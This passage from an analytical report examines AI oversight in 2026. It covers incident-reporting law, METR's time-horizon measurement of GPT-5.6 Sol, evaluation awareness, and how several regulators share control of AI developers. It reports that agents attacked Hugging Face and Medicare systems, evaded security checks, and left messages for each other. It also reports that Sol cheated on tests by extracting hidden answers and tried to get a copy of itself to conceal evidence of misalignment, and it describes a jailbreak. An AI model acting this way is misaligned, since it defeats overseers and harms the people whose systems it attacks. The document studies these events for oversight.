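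The laws also probably would not apply. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. It covers tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt in either case. Only the deception category could fit the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI could contest whether the attack met each part of it. The Medicare intrusion almost certainly falls outside the definition. Incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI filed one.

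The EU's reporting rules have a different gap. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty begins when a company places a model on the market. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not a prototype, also took part, so the duty might still apply because of its involvement.

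All of these reporting deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident. They therefore cannot shorten the 54 days in which OpenAI did not know about the Medicare intrusion, and they can give developers a reason not to look for incidents, just as the duty to report side effects can discourage drug companies from looking for them.

A duty to report near misses would have helped Hugging Face more. If OpenAI had been required to report any agent that reached the internet without permission, the reporting period would have started in late May, and even California's 15-day deadline would have passed a month before the attack. The regulator would then have needed someone who could tell a serious escape from a trivial one, which OpenAI's own staff failed to do. It might also receive many reports of trivial escapes.

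### Whistleblowers and outside evaluators

SB 53 also protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and share its reports with officers and directors at least every quarter.

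This would not have helped much here. A whistleblower is someone who sees a danger and believes that the company is ignoring or hiding it. The staff who saw the signs in May and June seem to have underestimated them, and nothing in the record suggests that anyone met resistance when trying to raise the alarm. Even if someone had used the anonymous channel on 27 June, a quarterly summary might not have reached the directors until after the attack was over. In the Medicare case, someone on the security team could have told Australia in August. But an employee who expected the company to send its own notice soon had little reason to take that risk, and a leak of aggregate statistics is not the kind of danger the law describes.

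Outside evaluators became involved in the Hugging Face case only after the attack. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, which both study AI risk, to assess the agents' behaviour, and that they published on the same day as OpenAI. According to The Next Web, they found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies but put less effort into avoiding humans. This supports having people pay more attention to agents' activity, although people had looked at it three times before the attack and drawn the wrong conclusion.

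The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September would be a different kind of channel. OpenAI's staff saw the May observation and the June alert separately, in different teams. An embedded evaluator who saw both might have asked why agents in separate runs were leaving each other messages. The benefit depends on what the evaluator may see, because one who received only a filtered selection of alerts would have been no better placed than the on-call staff. It also depends on whether the evaluator may tell anyone outside the company without the company's prior agreement.

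Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish records of what engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did. A victim could then identify an attacker by comparing logs. This would have closed the four-day gap in July if OpenAI had published its records almost immediately. Publishing the records would also reveal attack methods, so security teams might get most of the benefit more safely by sharing them confidentially.

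OpenAI's plan addresses escalation most directly. The company is writing a list of agent behaviours that staff must escalate, with a response for each level of severity. It also intends to specify who may pause an activity, who coordinates notices to affected parties and who approves a restart. Carlucci and colleagues could not find the names of the people responsible for several such decisions in the public documents. OpenAI has said it will name them but has not published the names.

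### Australia's new rules, so far

Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review on 10 November. One is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour and intrusions by agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) noted that the recommendations set no rule or start date, although some headlines described the reporting as a new duty. National standards, due by the end of the year, are meant to set out how companies must notify the government. The time limit for reporting was still unclear in November, and Information Age reported on 1 December that the government expected to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. OpenAI supports mandatory disclosure, which Kwon said would set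 clear expectations.

A duty to report to the government of the affected country would correct the main weakness of the American and European rules in this case. The Australian plan also includes some protection from penalties for companies that report in time, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. That would reduce their incentive not to look for incidents. The government is also considering making it a crime to fail to prevent harm by AI models, which would increase that incentive unless the protection covers the new offence.

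The police opened no investigation into the Medicare intrusion because nobody had formally reported a crime. Hugging Face, by contrast, had gone to law enforcement within days, before it knew who was responsible. The Australian government published the review's recommendations but not its findings, so other agencies cannot learn from the review why Services Australia's systems missed the agent.

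## What overseers believe about AI capability: the measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

In the agent incidents of 2026, the people who could have acted often lacked a report that someone else could have sent them. Overseers can also receive a report on time and form a wrong belief from it. Safety frameworks tie safeguards to levels of capability, so the choice of safeguards depends on what executives, directors and regulators believe a model can do. Their process models can be wrong from the start, out of date, based on a measurement of the wrong thing, or based on a misreading of a sound measurement.

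In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that took part in the attack on Hugging Face two weeks later. METR's best-known measure of capability gave three very different results for Sol.

### What a time horizon measures

The measure is the 50% time horizon. METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, defines it as the length of task at which it predicts that an AI agent will succeed half the time. The length of a task is the time a human expert needs for it. METR uses more than a hundred software tasks. For each model, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs every task about eight times, then fits a curve that links the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

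p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, and p(t) is the chance that the agent succeeds. The 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which that chance is one half, and b sets how steeply it falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon does not measure how long a model can keep running, a common misreading that eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) corrects. People also often forget how unreliable a 50 per cent success rate is. If b is 1 and the horizon is 11.3 hours, the agent reaches 80 per cent success on tasks of about 2.8 hours, and 95 per cent on tasks of about 36 minutes. A hospital that wants to rely on the agent needs the 95 per cent figure, while a regulator worried about one successful cyberattack may care about the 50 per cent figure or an even lower one.

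Growth in the horizon is also easy to misread. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The human completion times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis with code written mostly by AI, found that the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But if the human times were all off by as much as people typically differ from one another, each model's horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An 11-hour horizon could then be anything from about 5 to 26 hours. Overseers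 can therefore trust the growth rate more than any one model's score.

### Three estimates for one model

METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Sol did this more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In some tasks, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR (2026) published estimates for three ways of scoring these attempts.

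| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the lowest estimate puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos Preview. The highest estimate is nearly seven working weeks. The upper end of the middle interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

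An invented example shows why the results differ so much. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95 per cent of one-hour tasks and 60 per cent of 16-hour tasks. The curve through those two points falls to 50 per cent at about 25 hours, which is the agent's time horizon. If the agent instead succeeds on 80 per cent of the 16-hour tasks, the horizon rises to about 190 hours. When a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the curve has to be extended well past them to reach 50 per cent, so small changes in success on those tasks move the horizon a lot. Sol's cheating affected the longest tasks, and discarding those attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative ones.

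METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still assessed risk, using other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, would not make fully automated AI research possible, and did not reach the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

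### What a board or regulator could conclude

If a regulator required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, Sol would not need them under METR's standard scoring but would under either alternative. The rule would have to specify in advance how to score cheating, or the developer and the regulator would argue about it after seeing the result.

Averaging the three figures would not help, because they rest on different assumptions about what a cheating attempt shows about ability. Scoring the attempts as failures probably understates Sol's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Scoring them as successes overstates its skill at the tasks themselves, though finding a hidden answer also takes skill, which matters to anyone worried about hacking.

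The finding that Sol often broke the rules of its test is firmer than any of the estimates. Directors who asked only for the horizon would have received an unreliable number and missed the rule-breaking. The finding does not mean that METR could have predicted the attack on Hugging Face, but it was directly relevant to whether OpenAI should run Sol in hacking tests with its usual safeguards switched off.

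METR drew some reassurance from the same conduct. OpenAI's monitoring had detected incidents inside the company, and OpenAI had shared them, so METR thought that worse tendencies would probably come to light too. OpenAI's later chronology weakens that inference, because its staff seem to have noticed but underestimated both the agents' message board in May and the network alert that came the day after METR published. METR's post does not mention the message board, and METR's view of OpenAI's monitoring depended partly on what OpenAI chose to share.

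METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A regulator who relies on such a post depends on information that the regulated company can partly block.

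### Models that recognise a test

Sol also showed substantial awareness of its situation, and METR saw it reasoning about the test environment, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model can tell it is being tested, its behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. It might hide some of its ability, as Barrett and colleagues warned, or follow rules that it would break in ordinary use.

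METR was reassured partly because Sol misbehaved openly. In some of the incidents OpenAI reported, Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. If the number of incidents falls from one model to the next, overseers therefore cannot tell from the number alone whether training has improved the model or taught it to hide its misbehavior. METR thinks tests before release cannot settle this, because an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

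### Estimates that fell behind

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) exists to give governments a scientific understanding of AI risks, a mission it sets out in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It keeps its own time horizons for hacking tasks, using 80 per cent success instead of 50. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months. In February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

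The horizon grows about 2.8 times in a year if it doubles every 8 months, and nearly sixfold if it doubles every 4.7 months. An official who had planned on the November estimate would have been badly out of date within three months, and this problem gets worse when rules take years to change. AISI revised the estimate itself, promptly and in public, so this feedback loop worked. The remaining weakness was the test, which has only six tasks that take a human eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

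AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. This keeps results comparable over the years, but AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what current models can do. Without it, they succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The limited test is therefore useful to officials for tracking the trend, but not for judging what an attacker could do today.

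Anthropic's view of its own research speed may have gone out of date just as quickly. The company has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and it plans to have stronger security and internal monitoring by then. In an August risk report, it said it did not believe it had reached the threshold and invited METR to check, as Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones).

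METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on 11 weeks of work with the company. It estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. METR's estimate of the speed-up was higher than the 1.7 times that Anthropic had published with a recent model because METR included unreleased models.

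The estimate was higher than several specialists had expected. According to the blogger Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Zvi thinks the companies' public statements had already made a larger figure likely.

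The new estimate is also uncertain. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the speed-up. But according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still disclose the redactions and publish its main conclusions about risk.

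Anthropic's internal measures are harder still to interpret. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic disclosed that its own models made these ratings. A model rating the work of models like itself may share their blind spots and so miss errors that Anthropic would want to know about.

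Asking staff is a difficult alternative. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In informal polls in October, some employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because speeding up one person's work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

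### Where overseers may believe too much

Overseers can also overestimate what AI can do. Developers and governments have worried for years that chatbots would help people without training make biological weapons. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, AI gave novices no significant benefit in practical laboratory work on the main measure. Anyone who had inferred the danger from models' high scores on written biology tests had reason to lower their estimate, because knowing the steps of an experiment is different from being able to carry them out.

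The trial used models from mid-2025, though, and a result that is not statistically significant does not prove that AI gave no help. By contrast, Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports AISI's finding that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as non-experts with only the internet. AISI's internal studies also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI help. The plans don't contradict the trial, because writing a plan is a narrower achievement than completing the work. A regulator could reasonably conclude that the benefit from mid-2025 models was small or hard to detect, and that it needs a new trial with newer models.

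Software has a similar gap between tests and practice. Naam estimates that AI systems reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* is less pessimistic about the same work. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October 2026. Both accounts can be right because success falls slowly as tasks lengthen, so an agent can have nearly even odds on a three-hour task and still be dependable only on very short ones. Success also varies by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

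Two tests from late 2026 add to the case for caution. Epoch AI, a research institute, gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, including the two that lead its capability index. Hong (2026) reports this in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

METR updated its time horizons on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models do worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The longer tasks should make long time horizons easier to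 measure, but METR will still have to decide how to score a model that cheats on them.

These results limit what anyone should infer from the speed-up at Anthropic, which METR measured on tasks with easily checked answers. The speed-up could still be real, because a developer can gain a lot of speed from agents that write and test code while people choose the research.

### What directors and legislators believe

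There is very little public evidence about what people with formal authority over AI companies believe. The information that reaches them is easier to trace. Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that METR's chart is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of research on AI risks. This does not show whether ministers read the chart, or whether they mistake the time horizon it plots for the length of time a model runs.

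Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, said there was "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the overthrow of the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that he was speaking personally and that such short timelines are unusual even among people who fear AI takeover. His statement is not evidence of what the other directors believe, and as a long-standing specialist in AI risk he is hardly a typical director.

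Hearings are not much better as evidence of what legislators believe, because legislators ask questions to make points as well as to learn. A more direct method would be to give directors and legislators a report like METR's on Sol and ask them whether the model had passed a given threshold, how sure they were, and what would change their minds. Their answers would also show how many had noticed that METR trusted none of the three numbers.

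### Accurate beliefs do not guarantee action

Better measurement might change very little. Anthropic's chief executive publicly called for a slower pace in September, but METR found that as of October the company was still improving its models at about twice the earlier rate. This is weaker evidence of hypocrisy than it looks, since he had asked developers to slow down together and only weeks had passed. But it shows that someone can believe AI development is moving too fast and still lead a company that continues it. Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano has called for a pause until security and alignment are in much better shape, but Christiano has only one vote on OpenAI's board.

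An overseer with an accurate process model may still lack a goal that favours acting, and competition can weaken that goal even when the overseer's authority is secure. Overseers can, however, decide in advance what to do when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI paused some work on Astra without waiting for a precise measurement, and Anthropic's earlier policy also prescribed caution in such cases. When estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, as they do for Sol, such a rule would probably affect the decision more than a fourth estimate would.

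## Several regulators over one AI developer

Companies like Anthropic and OpenAI sell their models worldwide, so several governments may have to act on the same uncertain evidence about one model. In late 2026 the bodies that could constrain such a developer included the European Commission, national authorities in the EU, several American states, and the US Commerce Department and Federal Trade Commission. Government institutes also tested models but had no power to order changes. Having more controllers makes it more likely that one of them will notice a dangerous model, but controllers can also work against each other.

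### How shared control goes wrong

Leveson's book treats shared control as a source of accidents in itself. One of her examples is the 2002 collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany. An air traffic controller told one crew to descend, while their collision-avoidance system told them to climb. They obeyed the controller. The other crew obeyed their own system, which told them to descend, and the two aircraft collided. Leveson points out that they would have missed each other if both crews had followed the same source. Aviation authorities later made clear that pilots must follow the on-board system.

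She also describes a steelworks where accidents clustered at the boundary between the blast furnaces and the transport department. A signal that showed transport workers the state of a furnace had broken, and nobody repaired it because each department expected the other to. Controllers can also undo each other's work, as when the night shift in the food factory restarts the line that the inspector has stopped.

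Regulators can fail in all these ways. Two agencies might give a developer incompatible orders. Each might leave a danger for the other to handle, a risk the Vioxx analysis found in shared monitoring. Or one government might cancel a rule that another relies on. STAMP allows a process to have several controllers, but somebody has to settle in advance whose instruction prevails and who passes information to whom.

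### Bodies with legal powers

The European Commission has the broadest formal powers. Its AI Office has enforced the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, although enforcement for models already on sale before August 2025 starts only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The office can demand documents. If these are not enough, *Article 92*, in the Commission's online edition of the Act, allows the office to evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code and help from independent experts. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. For a company with sales of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

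National authorities in the EU have less power over the developer, because only the Commission may enforce the rules on general-purpose models, though they can ask it to act (Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024)). The AI Act treats a chatbot separately, as an "AI system" built on a model. Under an amendment of July 2026, the AI Office alone supervises most systems that a developer builds on its own model, according to the European Commission's *Article 75*. If a recruitment firm builds a tool to screen job applicants on an Anthropic model, the national authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises the model. If the authority cannot finish its investigation without information about the model, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant.

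The United States has no comparable federal law, so federal agencies use powers that Congress created for other purposes. The Commerce Department can require a licence before foreigners may use American technology. The FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into AI companies in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, as Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported. Eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws the day before.

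The FTC looks for unfair or deceptive conduct and harm to consumers, rather than assessing how dangerous a model is. It can more easily act against a company that exaggerates its safeguards than against one that honestly describes a dangerous model.

California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, lists both with Illinois's SB 315 among "recent and pending" state laws. The table's feedback column shows what each body can obtain, which may be more than it has used so far.

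| Body | Control actions | Feedback | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, through the AI Office | Request safeguards, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | Documents, access to models, scientists' alerts, incident reports | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| National authorities in the EU | Enforce rules on systems that other companies build on the model | Their own investigations, information from the AI Office | Fines and orders concerning those systems |
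| US Commerce Department | Require licences for foreign access | Reports from companies, talks with the developer | Penalties under export law |
| FTC | Investigate and sue over unfair or deceptive conduct | Subpoenaed documents, testimony | Civil penalties, court orders |
| California, with New York and Illinois adopting similar laws | Hold developers to safety and disclosure duties | Published frameworks, incident reports, whistleblowers | Monetary penalties in California |
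| State attorneys general | Sue under consumer protection law | Complaints, evidence from lawsuits | Court orders, penalties |

### Voluntary instruments

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on AI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as reported in the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, described the commitments as voluntary, and Trump called the accord "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The FTC's inquiry into AI safety became public the day after the signing. The accord and the inquiry are compatible, since a company can promise to police itself while an agency investigates it. However,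 the FTC's chairman also sits on a White House AI task force, which Engadget describes as aimed more at American leadership in the industry than at regulation.

| Instrument or body | What it does | Feedback | If the developer does not comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Commits companies to internal controls, an auditor and a board committee | The company's own controls and its auditor | No legal penalty |
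| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models and publishes findings | Access that the developer grants | It can only report or advise |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests models before release by agreement with developers | Access that the developer grants | It cannot stop the release |

Voluntary commitments can have legal effects. In the United States, the FTC can treat a false public promise as deception, so it could bring a case against a developer that advertised its compliance with the accord and then ignored it. In the EU, signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, but a developer can sign it to help show that it meets the binding duties in the AI Act.

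### Who could order an unsafe model withdrawn?

The European Commission has the most explicit power. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, it may request that a developer "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". It can fine a developer that does not comply. The request would cover only the EU market, so the model could stay on sale elsewhere.

The evidence the Commission needs is less clear. It can ask for safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". For withdrawal, a more drastic step, Article 93 requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission would probably still want an evaluation first, because a developer could challenge the request in court.

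The Act sets no deadline for any of this, and the process seems slow so far. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) or 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' intrusions, which both companies had disclosed in July. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January, four to six months after the disclosures. These inquiries concern possible fines, so the process might move faster in an emergency. The draft rules for such proceedings provided for interim measures in urgent cases, according to LexisNexis'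 *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*.

The US Commerce Department moved much faster in June 2026, ordering Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, three days after the company launched its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) puts the order at 5.21 pm on 12 June. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (John, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 is back online, the US lifts controls*).

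The evidence was a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used it to make the model find software weaknesses and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic disputed how serious this was, saying that less powerful models, including competitors', would respond to similar requests. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, but neither side explained what technical changes led to the reversal, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the order prevented harm, or whether the models were safer when they returned.

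The export order concerned foreigners, and it worked as a withdrawal only because Anthropic's systems could not sort users by nationality. If a developer could do so, the same order would leave a dangerous model available to every American citizen. The case still affected how other developers behaved. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 later that month, it accepted a government request to limit the model to a small group of partners at first, but said that such oversight "should not become the long-term default".

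The other bodies would need more time or the developer's cooperation. The FTC or a state attorney general could ask a court to stop sales, and a judge would decide how quickly to act and what proof to require. SB 53 relies on reports and penalties. The UK institute could warn the developer or the public. A national authority in Europe with concerns about a developer's own chatbot would have to refer the matter to the AI Office, which may take four months just to reply that it will act.

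Withdrawing a model from the market also does nothing about one that a company is still testing. The prototype that did most of the damage to Hugging Face was never on sale. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Some lawyers dispute that the Act covers models in testing at all. Bloomberg's sources also suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, although the Act exempts research activities. Even if the Commission is right, its authority would begin only after the escape. Of all these controllers, only the company can stop an internal test within minutes.

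### The conflicts so far

No published case shows two regulators giving one frontier developer incompatible orders about the same model. This may be because most of the powers are new, and because the EU gave one office sole charge of most of the overlapping cases. In October the FTC and the Commission were both asking OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. The inquiries overlapped but did not conflict, and two regulators may notice problems that one would miss. But the law limits how much they can help each other. For example, the AI Office may use information it collects under its powers over AI systems only for the purposes of the AI Act (Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*).

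Parts of the US government have disagreed over Anthropic. In March 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk, a term usually reserved for firms linked to foreign adversaries. One federal judge paused the label, while an appeals court refused to in a separate case, according to News Anyway. In late June the Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 to go to selected companies and government agencies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the work on Fable 5 had been meant "to ensure alignment across the US Government".

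Colorado is the clearest case of one controller undoing another's work. The state passed an AI law in 2024, and both Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department sued over it. Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that the new version relies on notices, and that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The federal government had not created requirements to replace them.

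### The dispute over federal pre-emption

Under the US constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, a principle called pre-emption. Congress has so far refused to use it broadly against state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump, acting without Congress, ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

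In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's as pre-empted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to pre-empt state law. If the FTC prevailed, it would weaken some of the state laws that constrain the AI developers it is investigating.

Several proposals for a federal law appeared in June 2026:

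- OpenAI proposed what it called "reverse federalism" on 2 June. Congress would adopt the main elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws and then override state rules on the same risks. CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block it, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline.
- Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill on 4 June. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours.
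- Anthropic proposed a testing system on 10 June, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" for AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate the companies that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases.

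#### The case for one controller

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argued at a panel in December that companies need one national standard. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported his example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may keep to do it. Much as at Überlingen, the two instructions make sense separately but are hard to follow together. Schruers added that such differences cost small businesses most. His association also estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but the estimate relies on the association's own assumptions about how quickly companies would adopt AI (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case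 for One AI Rulebook* (2026)).

The argument from consistency is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, but only a few states have passed laws about catastrophic risk from the largest models. OpenAI itself says the three main laws share common requirements. Khan cautions that the existing rules still differ in definitions, thresholds and reporting formats, so complying with them takes a company some work. But nobody has identified a duty in one of the three laws that would force a company to break another.

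Expertise is a better reason for a federal controller. The federal government has classified intelligence, specialists in biological and nuclear weapons, and secure computers that no state can match. Khan agrees that these assets exist but says agencies would need new arrangements for clearances and data sharing before they could use them to test models.

#### The case for several

A second controller can act when the first is slow, short of staff or mistaken. Under OpenAI's proposal, if CAISI were overloaded, it would miss deadlines and let models through, and the state laws that might have caught the problem would be gone. Khan mainly warns that Congress could override state laws in a day, while the methods for measuring loss of control, the certified auditors and the extra CAISI staff would take years to put in place. The change could replace SB 53, which already works to some extent,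 with a system that might not.

Extra controllers help less if they all depend on the same information. California relies largely on what the developer writes about its own models, and other states with similar laws would too, so an error in the developer's risk assessment could mislead all of them. The Commission's access to models is more useful as a check because it does not depend on the developer's summary.

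States can also try different approaches. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah who sat on the same panel as Schruers, called them "laboratories of democracy". OpenAI's federal proposal partly supports his view, since it borrows from state laws. But the frontier laws passed so far are similar, so they don't yet test many different approaches.

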